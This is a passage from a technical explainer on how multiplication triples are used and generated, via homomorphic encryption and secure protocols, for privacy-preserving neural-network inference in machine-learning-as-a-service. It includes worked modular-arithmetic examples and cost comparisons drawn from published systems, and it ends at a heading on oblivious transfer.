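# The cost of multiplication triples in secure multiparty inference for machine learning as a service

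## How a model runs on secret-shared data, and what a multiplication triple does

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider runs a trained model on inputs that clients send and returns the predictions, usually for a fee. Without added protection, the provider sees every input. Privacy law may forbid a hospital from sharing patient data this way, and a drug company screening a new molecule would have to reveal a valuable secret. The provider also wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a client or cloud host could copy and reuse.

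Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is the branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from inputs they keep hidden from one another. In its most common form for neural networks, the parties split every number into random-looking shares and do the arithmetic on the shares. Adding shared numbers takes very little work, but multiplying them requires a multiplication triple, a small bundle of random data prepared in advance. Each triple can be used only once, and a neural network performs millions of multiplications.

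Someone therefore has to keep making new triples. Two parties who distrust each other can do this with homomorphic encryption (HE), which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or with oblivious transfer (OT), in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages without the sender learning which. Both are resource-intensive. In *CryptGNN*, which describes a private-inference system for models that work on graphs, Sen, Ma and Borcea (2025) argue that making fresh triples by either method for every request is impractical for a service that handles many requests.

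### Who holds what

Private inference usually uses one of two arrangements. In the first, the client and the provider's server are the two computing parties. The client supplies the input, the server supplies the weights, and they exchange messages layer by layer until the client can read the answer. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, the client in this arrangement learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. However, the client's machine has to stay connected and do much of the computation.

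In the second arrangement, the client takes no part in the computation. The model owner splits the weights into shares and gives one share to each of several outside servers. The client does the same with its input, then adds up the shares of the prediction that come back. Mohassel and Zhang chose two servers for *SecureML* (2017), an early system for training models on shared data, so that clients could upload their shares once and then have nothing more to do. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) describe a system for screening drug candidates in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, and suggest that two independent cloud providers could run the servers, or the model owner together with an independent organisation.

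If a design uses outside servers, the client has to trust that they won't all pool their shares, which would let them read everything. This is called the non-collusion assumption, and its strength depends on the design. Sen and colleagues allow any number of servers and keep the secrets safe as long as one of them refuses to join the others. The first arrangement, in which client and server compute directly, doesn't need this assumption because the only two parties who could collude are the two whose secrets are at stake.

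A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may send anything. Most work on private inference protects only against semi-honest parties. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems that run Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They found the demonstrations concentrated on semi-honest, two-party computation with models about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by today's standards.

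### Arithmetic on shares

The arithmetic is the same in either arrangement, and two parties, server 0 and server 1, are enough to show it. All numbers are integers modulo 2^*l*, with *l* usually 32 or 64 because processors already discard overflow from 32-bit and 64-bit words. Small examples are easier to follow modulo 256.

To share the number 7, its owner draws a random number between 0 and 255, say 150, and gives it to server 0. Server 1 gets 7 − 150, which is 113 modulo 256. The shares add up to 263, which is 7 modulo 256. Server 1's share is a fixed number minus a random one, so it is as random as server 0's, and each share on its own has the same distribution whatever the secret is.

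Addition is local, meaning that no server has to send a message. If each server adds its share of *x* to its share of *y*, the two results are shares of *x* + *y*. Multiplying by a public constant is also local, and so is adding a public constant, provided only one server adds it. To compute 3·7 + 2 when the shares of 7 are 150 and 113, server 0 computes 3·150 + 2 = 196 modulo 256 and server 1 computes 3·113 = 83 modulo 256. The sum is 279, which is 23 modulo 256.

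Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. If the weights are public, each server can do that arithmetic alone. The drug-screening system of Pentyala and colleagues has public weights under the rules of the competition it entered, so its 2.6 million multiply-and-add steps on each secret molecule need no communication between servers. A provider that sells access to a private model keeps its weights secret, so its servers have to communicate to carry out these steps.

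Neural networks compute with fractions, but shares are integers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each number by 2^*f*, rounds it, and keeps track of the scale. With *f* = 16, 1.5 becomes 98,304 and 2 becomes 131,072. Negative numbers are stored in the upper half of the range, so −5 modulo 256 is 251, and the top bit gives the sign. Multiplying two encoded numbers doubles the number of fractional bits. The product of 98,304 and 131,072 is 3·2^32, so the servers have to divide by 2^16 to get back to 3·2^16, a step called truncation.

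Mohassel and Zhang showed that each server can truncate its own share without communicating with the other. Server 0 drops the last 16 bits of its share; server 1 negates its share, drops the bits and negates again. The reconstructed result is off by at most one in the last place, except with a small probability that depends on how much headroom the encoding leaves. For values below 2^32 in a 64-bit word, that probability is about one in two billion per truncation. The error can be huge in those cases, so some systems accept the extra overhead of exact truncation.

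### The triple protocol

Multiplying two secrets is where local work runs out. Write *x* = *x*₀ + *x*₁ and *y* = *y*₀ + *y*₁, with server 0 holding the first share of each and server 1 the second. Then

*xy* = *x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₁.

Server 0 can compute the first term and server 1 the last, but neither can compute the middle two alone, because both require a number from each server. The same problem arises when the client and server compute directly with each other. The server knows the weights in full, but it still has to multiply a weight by the client's share of the input.

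A multiplication triple, also called a Beaver triple, gets around this. It consists of shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c* = *ab*. No server knows *a*, *b* or *c*; each holds one share of all three. Given such a triple, the servers go through these steps:

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*.
2. The servers send each other the results and add them up, so that both now know *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*.
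3. Each server computes its share of *z* = *c* + *d*·*b* + *e*·*a* + *d*·*e*. Only one of them adds the last term.

The formula is right because *x* = *a* + *d* and *y* = *b* + *e*, so *xy* = (*a* + *d*)(*b* + *e*) = *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de*. By step 3, *d* and *e* are public, so every remaining product is a public number times a share, which each party can compute locally.

In an example modulo 256, the values to multiply are *x* = 7 and *y* = 9, and the triple uses *a* = 100 and *b* = 200. The product *ab* is 20,000, so *c* = 20,000 mod 256 = 32. The shares are arbitrary random draws.

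| | Value | Server 0 | Server 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 150 | 113 |
| *y* | 9 | 30 | 235 |
| *a* | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| *b* | 200 | 240 | 216 |
| *c* | 32 | 180 | 108 |
| *d* = *x* − *a* (opened) | 163 | 73 | 90 |
| *e* = *y* − *b* (opened) | 65 | 46 | 19 |
| *z* | 63 | 116 | 203 |

Server 0 computes its share of the product as 180 + 163·240 + 65·77 + 163·65 = 116, and server 1 computes its share as 108 + 163·216 + 65·23 = 203, both modulo 256. The shares add up to 319, which is 63 modulo 256, the product of 7 and 9.

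The servers have seen 163 and 65, but they can't work back to 7 and 9. For every possible *x*, exactly one *a* would have produced 163, and all values of *a* were equally likely, so 163 is as consistent with *x* = 200 as with *x* = 7. The exchange takes one round of messages, in which each server sends two numbers (16 bytes at 64-bit precision). Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round.

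Beaver introduced the idea in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (CRYPTO 1991, published 1992). Beaver's setting was different, with any number of players, most of them honest, and shares that were points on a polynomial. Secret multiplication there took several rounds of intensive interaction at every level of a calculation. Beaver proposed doing every multiplication on random inputs beforehand, all at once, and correcting the products when the real inputs arrived. The corrections are *d* and *e* with the sign reversed. The number of secret multiplications stays the same, but they all happen in one parallel batch at the start, and each later level takes a single round.

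This protocol assumes semi-honest servers. A malicious server can change the result. Suppose server 0 adds 1 to its share of *d* before sending it and then uses the altered *d* itself. Both servers then use 164, and the formula gives *xy* + *y*, or 72, instead of 63. The other server can't detect the change, because *d* looks random either way. Protocols against malicious parties therefore attach a tag to every shared value and check the tags before anyone accepts the output. In the best-known family of these protocols, the tag is the value multiplied by a secret key. The triples need tags too, and the protocol must check that *c* equals *ab*, so a malicious-secure triple takes more work to make than a semi-honest one.

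### Why a triple serves only once

Suppose the servers keep the same *a* for a second request, in which *x* is 12. They open 12 − 100, which is 168 modulo 256. In the first request they opened 163. The opened values differ by 5, and so do the two clients' secrets. Sen and colleagues say a triple should not be reused for a new request because the opened values would disclose how the data changed between requests.

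A server can sometimes learn more than the difference between the inputs. If one of the servers colludes with the second client, it knows that the second input was 12. Working modulo 256, it can then compute *a* = 12 − 168 = 100 and recover the first client's input from 163 + 100 = 263, which is 7. A planted client is a realistic threat for a service open to anyone with a credit card, and Sen and colleagues include one in their list of attackers.

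Beaver called the list of precomputed products a "one-time table" and compared it to the one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message perfectly as long as nobody uses the same key twice. Likewise, a mask must never cover two different secrets, though it can safely cover the same secret again because the servers would only open the same value a second time.

### Matrix triples

Reusing a mask for the same value makes private neural networks practical. In a matrix product, each entry of the left matrix takes part in many scalar multiplications, and ordinary triples would give it a new mask for each one, even though its value stays the same. Mohassel and Zhang instead mask each entry once. A matrix triple consists of shares of two random matrices *A* and *B* and of their matrix product *C*. To multiply *X* by *Y*, the servers open *D* = *X* − *A* and *E* = *Y* − *B* and compute shares of *Z*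 = *C* + *D*·*B* + *A*·*E* + *D*·*E*, which is the scalar formula with the factors kept in order.

In the base version of BERT, one weight product for an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) multiplies a 128×768 matrix by a 768×768 matrix. This takes 128·768·768, or about 75.5 million, scalar multiplications.

| | One triple per scalar multiplication | One matrix triple |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the triples | about 226 million | 786,432 |
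| Each server's stored shares, at 64 bits | 1.8 GB | 6.3 MB |
| Numbers each server sends to open the masks | about 151 million | 688,128 |
| Time to send them at 1 gigabit per second | 9.7 seconds | 44 milliseconds |

The matrix triple is 288 times smaller, but preparing it still takes all 75.5 million multiplications needed to compute *C* from *A* and *B*. If no single party may know *A* and *B*, that work has to happen under encryption or something like it. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) estimates that each server also does about three times the multiplications of the unprotected product online. It reports that matrix products took 36% to 51% of the running time of private inference and 67% to 86% of the energy.

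Public weights don't always remove the need for these triples. Attention in a Transformer multiplies two matrices that both come from the client's input, so both factors are secret even when the weights are public. Pentyala and colleagues kept attention out of the secret part of their model for this reason.

### Comparisons and bit triples

Between the matrix products, a network applies simple functions to individual numbers. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. To compute it, the servers need the sign of a shared number, which neither share reveals. For example, suppose shares are added modulo 256 and server 0 holds 201. If server 1 holds 60, the secret is 5. If server 1 holds 50, the secret is 251, which stands for −5. The sign therefore can't be determined from server 0's share alone.

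The two cases differ in whether a 1 carries into the top bit. Without its top bit, 201 becomes 73. In the first case, 73 + 60 = 133, which overflows seven bits and carries a 1 into the top position. In the second, 73 + 50 = 123, and nothing carries. The sign is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two shares' top bits and that carry, so the servers must compute the carry bit by bit, although each server knows only one of the two numbers being added.

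The parties find the sign of a shared number by applying the same method to single bits. Sharing modulo 2 splits a bit into two random bits whose XOR is the secret. XOR is addition modulo 2, so each party can compute it on its own shares without communicating. AND is multiplication modulo 2, so each AND uses up a new bit triple, which consists of shared random bits *a* and *b* and a shared bit *c* = *a* AND *b*. Computing a carry takes one AND per bit position, so finding the sign of a 64-bit number takes 63 bit triples.

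The simplest circuit processes the bit positions one at a time, with a round of messages for each. Tang and colleagues measured a network delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle. At that delay, 63 rounds would take more than two seconds for a single layer of ReLUs, even a small one. Faster adder circuits need fewer rounds but more bits of communication. After the comparison, the servers still need two ordinary triples per ReLU, one to convert the shared sign bit into a number modulo 2^*l* and one to multiply that number by *x*.

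Other functions reduce to the same operations. GELU, the smooth curve that many Transformers use in place of ReLU, is nearly flat on the far left and nearly a straight line on the far right. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that use a polynomial for the short stretch in the middle and two comparisons to select the piece that applies. Softmax, which turns a row of attention scores into proportions, is harder. A common method subtracts the row's largest score from all the others, sets the exponential to zero below a cut-off, and approximates it by repeated squaring above the cut-off. For a row of 128 scores, this takes 127 comparisons to find the largest and 128 for the cut-off. BERT's base version has 18,432 such rows for a 128-token input, so softmax alone takes about 4.7 million comparisons. At 63 bit triples per comparison,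 that is nearly 300 million bit triples.

These counts help explain why Li and colleagues cite one system in which such functions account for more than 85% of the running time, and another with around 60%. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the 36% to 51% that Tang and colleagues report for matrix products alone, but the models, networks and hardware all differ. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems could be compared directly. The balance between matrix triples and bit triples probably depends on the deployment. Exact truncation increases the number of bit triples needed. *SecONNds* (2025), a system for private image recognition, uses them for truncation, for ReLU and for picking the largest value in a window.

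### The offline and the online phase

A triple doesn't depend on the client's data, so its random numbers *a* and *b* can be generated a day or a month before the client sends any. The parties only need to know in advance how many triples the model will use and in what shapes, which follows from the model's architecture and the maximum input size. Beaver had already noted that the table depends on the calculation only through its length. In *SoK*, a survey of such protocols, Sun and Makri credit a later design, by Claudio Orlandi in 2009, with introducing a fully separate preparation phase.

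The work therefore splits into two phases. The offline phase covers everything that can be done before the client's input is known, mainly making the triples. The online phase starts when the input arrives and needs only some integer arithmetic, with short messages in between. Pentyala and colleagues estimate its duration as the computing time, plus the number of rounds times the network delay, plus the bytes sent divided by the bandwidth. For the BERT weight product above, on Tang's 35-millisecond, one-gigabit-per-second link, the two network terms come to about 80 milliseconds.

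"Offline" refers to when the work can happen, not how much of it there is, and published speeds often leave this work out. The competition that Pentyala and colleagues won timed only the online phase, so their figure of under 10 milliseconds per prediction excludes the preparation. Das and colleagues found that papers on private Transformers switch between reporting online, offline and end-to-end latency.

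De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a comparison of general-purpose MPC protocols, recommend preparing triples in idle periods so that the preparation doesn't delay responses to requests. BERT's base version has twelve layers, each with six products involving weight matrices. If every product takes a fresh matrix triple, one 128-token request uses about 106 million triple entries. At 64 bits per entry, that is roughly 850 megabytes of shares for each server, not counting the attention products or bit triples.

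## Making triples with homomorphic encryption

Every BERT request needs its own 850 megabytes of shares. A single party could draw *A* and *B*, multiply them in a fraction of a second and hand out the shares, but anyone who knows *A* and *B* can unmask the values they hide. With HE, the two computing parties produce the triples together, and each learns only its own shares.

With homomorphic encryption (HE), a client and a provider who distrust each other can make triples without finding an outsider they both trust. HE also sends little data. For the BERT weight product, which has 75.5 million scalar multiplications, a 2025 system exchanged about 5 megabytes. When the client is one of the two parties, it only encrypts and decrypts, while the provider's machines do the multiplying. But HE computation is slow. *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* (Garimella,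 Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown against ordinary arithmetic at four to six orders of magnitude.

### The cross terms

The two servers each draw random shares of *a* and *b*. The product they need is

*c* = (*a*₀ + *a*₁)(*b*₀ + *b*₁) = *a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀ + *a*₁*b*₁.

Server 0 computes *a*₀*b*₀ alone and server 1 computes *a*₁*b*₁ alone. The two middle terms, the cross terms, each need a number from both servers, and HE supplies them:

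1. Server 0 encrypts *a*₀ and *b*₀ under its own key and sends both ciphertexts to server 1, which can't read them.
2. Server 1 multiplies the encrypted *a*₀ by its own plain *b*₁ and the encrypted *b*₀ by its own plain *a*₁, then adds the results. It now holds an encryption of *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀.
3. Server 1 draws a random mask *r*, subtracts it under the encryption, and sends the ciphertext back.
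4. Server 0 decrypts, adds *a*₀*b*₀, and keeps the sum as its share of *c*. Server 1 keeps *a*₁*b*₁ + *r*.

This method can produce the triple from the earlier example, with all arithmetic modulo 256. Server 0 holds 77 and 240, and server 1 holds 23 and 216. The cross terms are 77·216 = 248 and 23·240 = 144, which add up to 136. If server 1 draws *r* = 4, server 0 decrypts 132. Server 0's local term is 77·240 = 48, so its share of *c* is 48 + 132 = 180. Server 1's local term is 23·216 = 104, so its share is 104 + 4 = 108. The shares add up to 32, the correct value of *c*.

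Server 1 sees only ciphertexts. Server 0 sees 132, which is uniformly random because *r* is. Without the mask, server 0 would have seen 136, which would have given it an equation linking server 1's two secret shares.

The encryption scheme only has to add ciphertexts and multiply them by known numbers, which is much faster than multiplying ciphertexts together. De Viti and colleagues describe the method for any number of parties, with each ordered pair running the exchange for one cross term. Three parties therefore need six exchanges, and ten need ninety.

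### Thousands of products in one ciphertext

These schemes are practical because one ciphertext holds thousands of numbers. Each ciphertext takes up hundreds of kilobytes, so sending one for every small number would be too wasteful.

The ciphertexts come from lattice-based cryptography, and each consists of two polynomials with *N* coefficients, where every coefficient is an integer modulo a large number *q*. The message is also a polynomial, with coefficients modulo a smaller number *t*. Roh, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Flash*, a private-inference system for image models, give the encryption formula for a party that holds the secret key *s*. The party draws a random polynomial *u* and a polynomial *ε* of small random errors, called noise, and computes

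*c*₀ = −(*u*·*s* + *ε*) + Δ·*m* and *c*₁ = *u*, where Δ is *q*/*t* rounded down.

To decrypt, it computes *c*₀ + *c*₁·*s*, which leaves Δ·*m* − *ε*. Dividing by Δ and rounding removes the noise, provided the noise is smaller than half of Δ. Multiplying both halves of the ciphertext by a known polynomial multiplies the message by the same polynomial, but it also increases the noise, so *q* has to be much larger than *t* to leave room for that growth.

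If *t* is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2*N*, a standard encoding turns one polynomial multiplication into *N* separate multiplications, one in each "slot". The four steps above then produce *N* triples at once.

*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a two-party system for private Transformers, uses 8,192 slots and a *q* of about 148 bits for this kind of product, so one ciphertext is 2 × 8,192 × 148 bits, or 303 kilobytes. The slots work modulo a prime while the shares are modulo 2^64, and the product of two 64-bit numbers can fill 128 bits, so *t* has to exceed 2^128. *BumbleBee* builds *t* from three primes of about 45 bits and handles each one separately, which takes three ciphertexts in each direction. The total is 1.8 megabytes for 8,192 cross terms, or 222 bytes each.

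They measured less traffic, 106 bytes per cross term. The difference probably comes from two common optimizations. A sender can replace the random polynomial *u* with the short seed that generated it, and the other side can round its reply to a smaller modulus. Each triple needs two cross terms, so making it takes 212 bytes of traffic, and each server stores 24 bytes of the result. Returning both cross terms in one reply, as in step 3, would save about a quarter of the traffic.

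Much of the size of *q* is needed for privacy. When server 0 decrypts the reply, it can also recover the noise, which server 1 has multiplied by its secret numbers. Server 1 therefore adds a much larger random error to hide any trace of those numbers, a step known as noise flooding. Lu and colleagues use 98 bits of flooding noise, which together with a 45-bit message fills nearly all of the 148 bits of *q*.

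An older method, which Lu and colleagues use for comparison, also needed a mask *r* about 40 bits longer than the product it hid, which pushed *t* to about 2^168. Lu and colleagues first scale one factor by *t*/2^64, so that overflow modulo *t* coincides with overflow modulo 2^64 and an ordinary uniform mask is enough. The result can be off by one in the last place, but later truncation discards this error. The scaling reduced traffic by about 24%.

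### One encrypted exchange per layer

Scalar triples would still be unsuitable for a weight product, because the 75.5 million triples for the BERT example, at 212 bytes each, would take 16 gigabytes of traffic. The parties can instead run the exchange on whole matrices. This is even simpler when the provider is one of the two parties, because the provider knows the weights and nobody has to mask them.

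DELPHI, a client-server system from 2020 that Garimella and colleagues took as their baseline, works this way. Before the request arrives, the two sides do the following for each layer with weight matrix *W*:

1. The client draws a random vector *r* and sends the server an encryption of it.
2. The server draws a random vector *s*, computes an encryption of *W*·*r* − *s*, and sends it back.
3. The client decrypts and stores *W*·*r* − *s*.

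Once the client has the real input *x*, it sends *x* − *r* to the server. The server computes *W*·(*x* − *r*) + *s* on plain numbers, at ordinary speed. This result and the client's stored *W*·*r* − *s* add up to *W*·*x*, so the two sides hold shares of the layer's output. Neither side has run HE since the input arrived. For the next layer, DELPHI computes ReLU in a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit of logic gates that one party prepares and the other evaluates once. The circuit subtracts that layer's *r* before the server sees the output.

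This is a matrix triple with one factor unmasked. For BERT's weight products, it reduces the client's storage from 850 megabytes to about 170, because the mask for the weights was the largest part of each triple. But the vector *r* is a mask, so it can be used for only one request, and the encrypted exchange has to run once per layer for every new one, even though *W* never changes.

Garimella and colleagues measured 1,080 seconds of HE per inference in their baseline. The vectors *r* are all random and independent, so no layer's exchange depends on another's. Running every layer in parallel made this step 9.7 times as fast.

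### Why rotations are slow, and how to avoid them

Most of that time is spent adding up values held in different slots. Slot-wise multiplication puts *w*₁*x*₁, *w*₂*x*₂ and so on in separate slots, but a matrix product needs their sum, and HE can't directly add two slots of the same ciphertext. The server has to copy the ciphertext, rotate the copy so that its contents move along by some number of slots, and add it to the original. Adding up 768 slots takes ten rounds of this. Arranging the data carefully lets many sums share rotations, but a large layer still needs a lot of them.

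A rotation takes much more computation than a multiplication by a known number. Rearranging the coefficients is quick, but only a rearranged version of the secret key can decrypt the result. To bring the ciphertext back under the original key, the server splits one of its two polynomials into several pieces with small coefficients, converts each piece with a number-theoretic transform (the integer counterpart of a Fourier transform), and multiplies it by special keys that the client sent in advance. The server needs a different set of keys for every rotation distance. Splitting into fewer pieces is faster but adds more noise, and too much noise makes the decryption wrong. Roh and colleagues found rotation the slowest of the basic operations. They kept it but made it faster by encoding the data differently, and their convolutions ran 4 to 94 times as fast as earlier ones.

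Another solution is to stop using slots. Multiplying two polynomials already adds up products, because the coefficient of each power of *X* collects every pair of terms whose exponents add up to that power. To compute the dot product of (1, 2) and (9, 11), write one vector in order and the other in reverse:

(1 + 2*X*)(11 + 9*X*) = 11 + 31*X* + 18*X*².

The middle coefficient, 1·9 + 2·11 = 31, is the dot product, and the server computes it with one multiplication and no rotations. Whole blocks of a matrix fit into one polynomial if the rows and columns are spaced so that their dot products appear in different coefficients. This method doesn't need slots, so the message modulus doesn't have to be prime and can be 2^64, as it is for the shares.

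*Cheetah* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is a client-server system built on this kind of packing. It ran ResNet50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, over a wide-area network in under 2.5 minutes with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. It was about 5.6 times as fast as CrypTFlow2, a system from 2020, and sent 12.9 times less data. Part of the gain came from protocol improvements other than the packing.

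With coefficient packing, most of the coefficients in the reply are useless by-products, like the 11 and the 18 in the example, but the server still has to mask and send them. For a 16×768 matrix times a 768×3072 matrix, Lu and colleagues estimate about 25 megabytes of ciphertexts. Gathering the useful coefficients into fewer ciphertexts reduces that to 2.9 megabytes, but the known method extracts them one by one, and each extraction is about as slow as a rotation.

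Their own method removes the useless coefficients instead. Replacing *X* with −*X* in a polynomial flips the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient, so adding the result to the original cancels the odd ones and doubles the even ones. Further steps of the same kind leave only every 64th coefficient. The server can then shift 64 such ciphertexts, each one position further than the last, and add them into a single full one. With these settings, the number of slow operations falls to about 1.6% of what it was.

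For the BERT weight product, 12 ciphertexts go to the server and 12 come back. The output matrix has 98,304 numbers, which exactly fill the 12 returned ciphertexts.

| Work under HE | Traffic | 1 Gbit/s, 0.5 ms delay | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 cross terms, older exact method | 140 MB | 2.39 s | 5.33 s |
| 1,048,576 cross terms, Lu and colleagues | 106 MB | 1.71 s | 4.02 s |
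| 128×768 by 768×768, coefficient packing alone | 30 MB | 0.66 s | 1.06 s |
| The same, useful coefficients picked out singly | 5 MB | 7.07 s | 7.85 s |
| The same, useless coefficients erased | 5 MB | 0.51 s | 0.52 s |

Lu and colleagues took these measurements on two Alibaba cloud machines with 64 virtual cores each, using 25 threads per machine and leaving out key generation. The running time doesn't depend on whether the inputs are random, so the figures also apply to making triples. They amount to about 300,000 ordinary triples per second on the faster network and 130,000 on the slower one.

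For the matrix product, HE used about half a bit of traffic per scalar multiplication. A library based on oblivious transfer (OT), which Lu and colleagues ran for comparison, sent 18 gigabytes and took 160 seconds on the faster network. The comparison somewhat overstates HE's advantage, since the library used an older form of OT with heavy traffic.

The client's part is small. Roh and colleagues measured about a quarter of a millisecond to encrypt one ciphertext, so the client would need around 3 milliseconds to encrypt the 12 it sends for this product, allowing for somewhat different parameters. The server's part is the bottleneck. In Lu and colleagues' run of GPT-2, a language model of about BERT's size, the products with the model's weights took 58 seconds for a 128-token input, not counting the embedding lookup. A provider that prepared those products in advance would keep a 64-core machine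 busy for about a minute per request.

### What malicious parties force the others to check

Everything so far assumes that both parties follow the protocol. If server 0 encrypts its shares with far more noise than it should, the noise in the reply will contain server 1's numbers at a scale too large for 98 bits of flooding to hide, and server 0 can recover them when it decrypts. If server 1 adds an error to its reply, *c* won't equal *ab*, and every product that uses that triple will be wrong.

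The best-known defences come from SPDZ, a family of protocols that Damgård and colleagues began in 2012. *MD-ML* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces the family's history. SPDZ made its triples with HE and protected shared values with the tags described earlier, using a secret key *α* that no party knows. MASCOT replaced the HE with oblivious transfer because HE and its proofs required so much computation. Overdrive then made HE competitive again with more efficient proofs.

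The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they show the other party that a ciphertext's message and noise are within the permitted size without revealing anything else. This prevents the attack with oversized noise.

Overdrive has two versions, LowGear and HighGear. In LowGear, each pair of parties runs the exchange from the four steps above. In HighGear, all parties encrypt under one common key, add up their ciphertexts, multiply the encrypted sums and decrypt the result together, with a single joint proof for everyone's ciphertexts. HighGear has to multiply ciphertexts by each other, which takes more computation, but it avoids the pairwise exchanges, whose number grows with the number of parties.

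Tags increase the work of making a triple because the parties need shares of *α*·*a*, *α*·*b* and *α*·*c* as well as of *a*, *b* and *c*. Each tag is another product of two shared secrets, so with two parties the number of cross terms per triple rises from two to eight.

Tags also work less well modulo 2^64. A cheater who adds 2^63 to a value changes its tag by *α*·2^63, which is zero whenever *α* is even, so such a cheat would pass half the time. SPDZ2k, a version for powers of two, computes modulo 2^(64+*s*) instead. This reduces the cheater's chance of success to about 2^−*s* but requires longer numbers.

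That leaves the question whether *c* really equals *ab*, and the usual check sacrifices a second triple (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′) to find out. Once both triples are fixed, the parties draw a random public number *ρ* and open *σ* = *ρ*·*a* − *a*′ and *τ* = *b* − *b*′. They then open

*ρ*·*c* − *c*′ − *σ*·*b*′ − *τ*·*a*′ − *σ*·*τ*.

If *c* is wrong by *δ* and *c*′ by *δ*′, this comes to *ρ*·*δ* − *δ*′. If both triples are correct, the result is zero. Modulo a prime, a wrong *c* gives zero for only one value of *ρ*, and the cheater had to choose the errors before knowing *ρ*. The parties then discard the second triple because the check used it as a mask.

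Hasler, Krips and colleagues (2023) modified LowGear so that it no longer needs this step, which saves rounds and bandwidth. *TopGear 2.0*, by Cha, Hwang and colleagues, uses better packing to generate matrix triples with tags faster.

The best recent evidence on how HE compares in this setting comes from De Viti and colleagues, who ran protocols from one software library on three machines with Xeon Gold 6244 processors, using a single core of each. Among protocols that stay secure against malicious parties even if all but one collude, LowGear, which uses HE, was the fastest at multiplying two 128×128 matrices (about two million scalar multiplications). But MASCOT and SPDZ2k, which make their triples with oblivious transfer, were faster on a dot product of 65,536 terms. The most likely reason is that HE has fixed overhead from keys, proofs and large batches, which is only worthwhile when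 a computation uses a great many triples, as neural networks do.

De Viti and colleagues found that two HE-based protocols, Hemi and Temi, performed best on comparisons, dot products and matrix products among semi-honest protocols that tolerate the same number of colluding parties. They timed each protocol as a whole, so the results don't show how long triple generation took on its own.

Full protection remains slow however the parties make their triples. Yuan and colleagues cite a comparison on MobileNet, a small image model, in which a protocol secure against a malicious majority was 277 times slower than one that assumes most parties are honest. Rieder and Sorbera (2026) still describe triple generation as the most demanding task in the SPDZ family of protocols.

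### Encrypting the live values instead

The four-step exchange does not require *a* and *b* to be random. If the servers run it on their shares of the real *x* and *y*, they get shares of *xy* directly, without making a triple. Lu and colleagues do this for every matrix product and every multiplication in an activation function.

The direct method takes less work overall. Each triple requires one HE exchange to make and a second exchange, of masked values, to use, whereas the direct method requires only the HE exchange. The servers also have no triples to store, and none are wasted when an input is shorter than the maximum the provider prepared for.

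The parties can also reuse encryptions of live values. To evaluate the polynomial in GELU, they need *x*², *x*³ and *x*⁴. A square has only one distinct cross term, 2*x*₀*x*₁, so it takes half as much work as an ordinary product. Computing *x*³ uses the ciphertexts that one party has already sent for *x*² and *x*⁴, so that step needs only the replies.

They give up the offline phase, so all the HE runs while the client waits. On the machines described above, BERT-base with 128 tokens took 2.55 minutes on the faster network and 4.86 on the slower one, with 6.4 gigabytes of traffic. For GPT-2 on the faster network, matrix products took about 103 of 184 seconds. For LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, they took about 335 of the 478 seconds needed to produce one token from an eight-token prompt.

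Much of this could move offline with little extra work. For a product with the provider's weights, where the client holds a share *x*₀ of the input, the client could pick *r* the day before and run the DELPHI exchange on it. At request time, it would send *x*₀ − *r*, about 790 kilobytes for a 128×768 matrix, and the server would finish the product on unencrypted numbers. The amount of HE is the same in both versions. For GPT-2, this would shorten the client's wait by 58 seconds and move some 460 megabytes of communication offline. For attention, where both factors are secret, the parties would need a full matrix triple and would have to open two masked matrices, but the amount of HE would again be the same.

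The direct method therefore takes longer to return an answer, but it requires less total work and a simpler system. It is a reasonable choice for a provider whose machines are always busy, but a poor one if they are idle at night.

A system that works on live values can still do a little of its work in advance, because only the term Δ·*m* in the encryption formula depends on the data. In Roh and colleagues' measurements, such preparation reduced the time to produce a ciphertext from 248 to 26 microseconds. It speeds up encryption, which the client usually does, but not the server's multiplications.

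For those, the remaining options are faster hardware and fewer conversions between ciphertexts and shares. Lu and colleagues mention studies in which GPUs made the rotation-like operations up to a hundred times faster. BLB, from *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025), uses GPUs and also keeps data encrypted across neighbouring linear steps, where earlier systems converted back to shares after each one. On BERT and GPT-2 models, it used half as much traffic as BumbleBee and ran 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up is far less than a hundredfold, probably because BumbleBee had already removed most of the rotations and GPUs don't speed up the network. Keeping data encrypted through the whole model means running it under fully homomorphic encryption, which needs no triples.

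HE is inefficient for comparisons, which work on single bits. With 8,192 slots, the smallest prime that fits the encoding is 65,537, so each bit takes a 17-bit slot even before the ciphertext's overhead. BERT's softmax alone needs nearly 300 million bit triples. Lu and colleagues therefore use oblivious transfer for the comparisons.

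## Making triples with oblivious transfer

Oblivious transfer (OT) works on single bits, so it suits the comparisons for which HE is wasteful. After a short setup, it needs only symmetric cryptography, such as hash functions and the AES cipher. Most processors have dedicated instructions for AES, so the computation is fast, but the two parties have to exchange a lot of data.

### One message out of two

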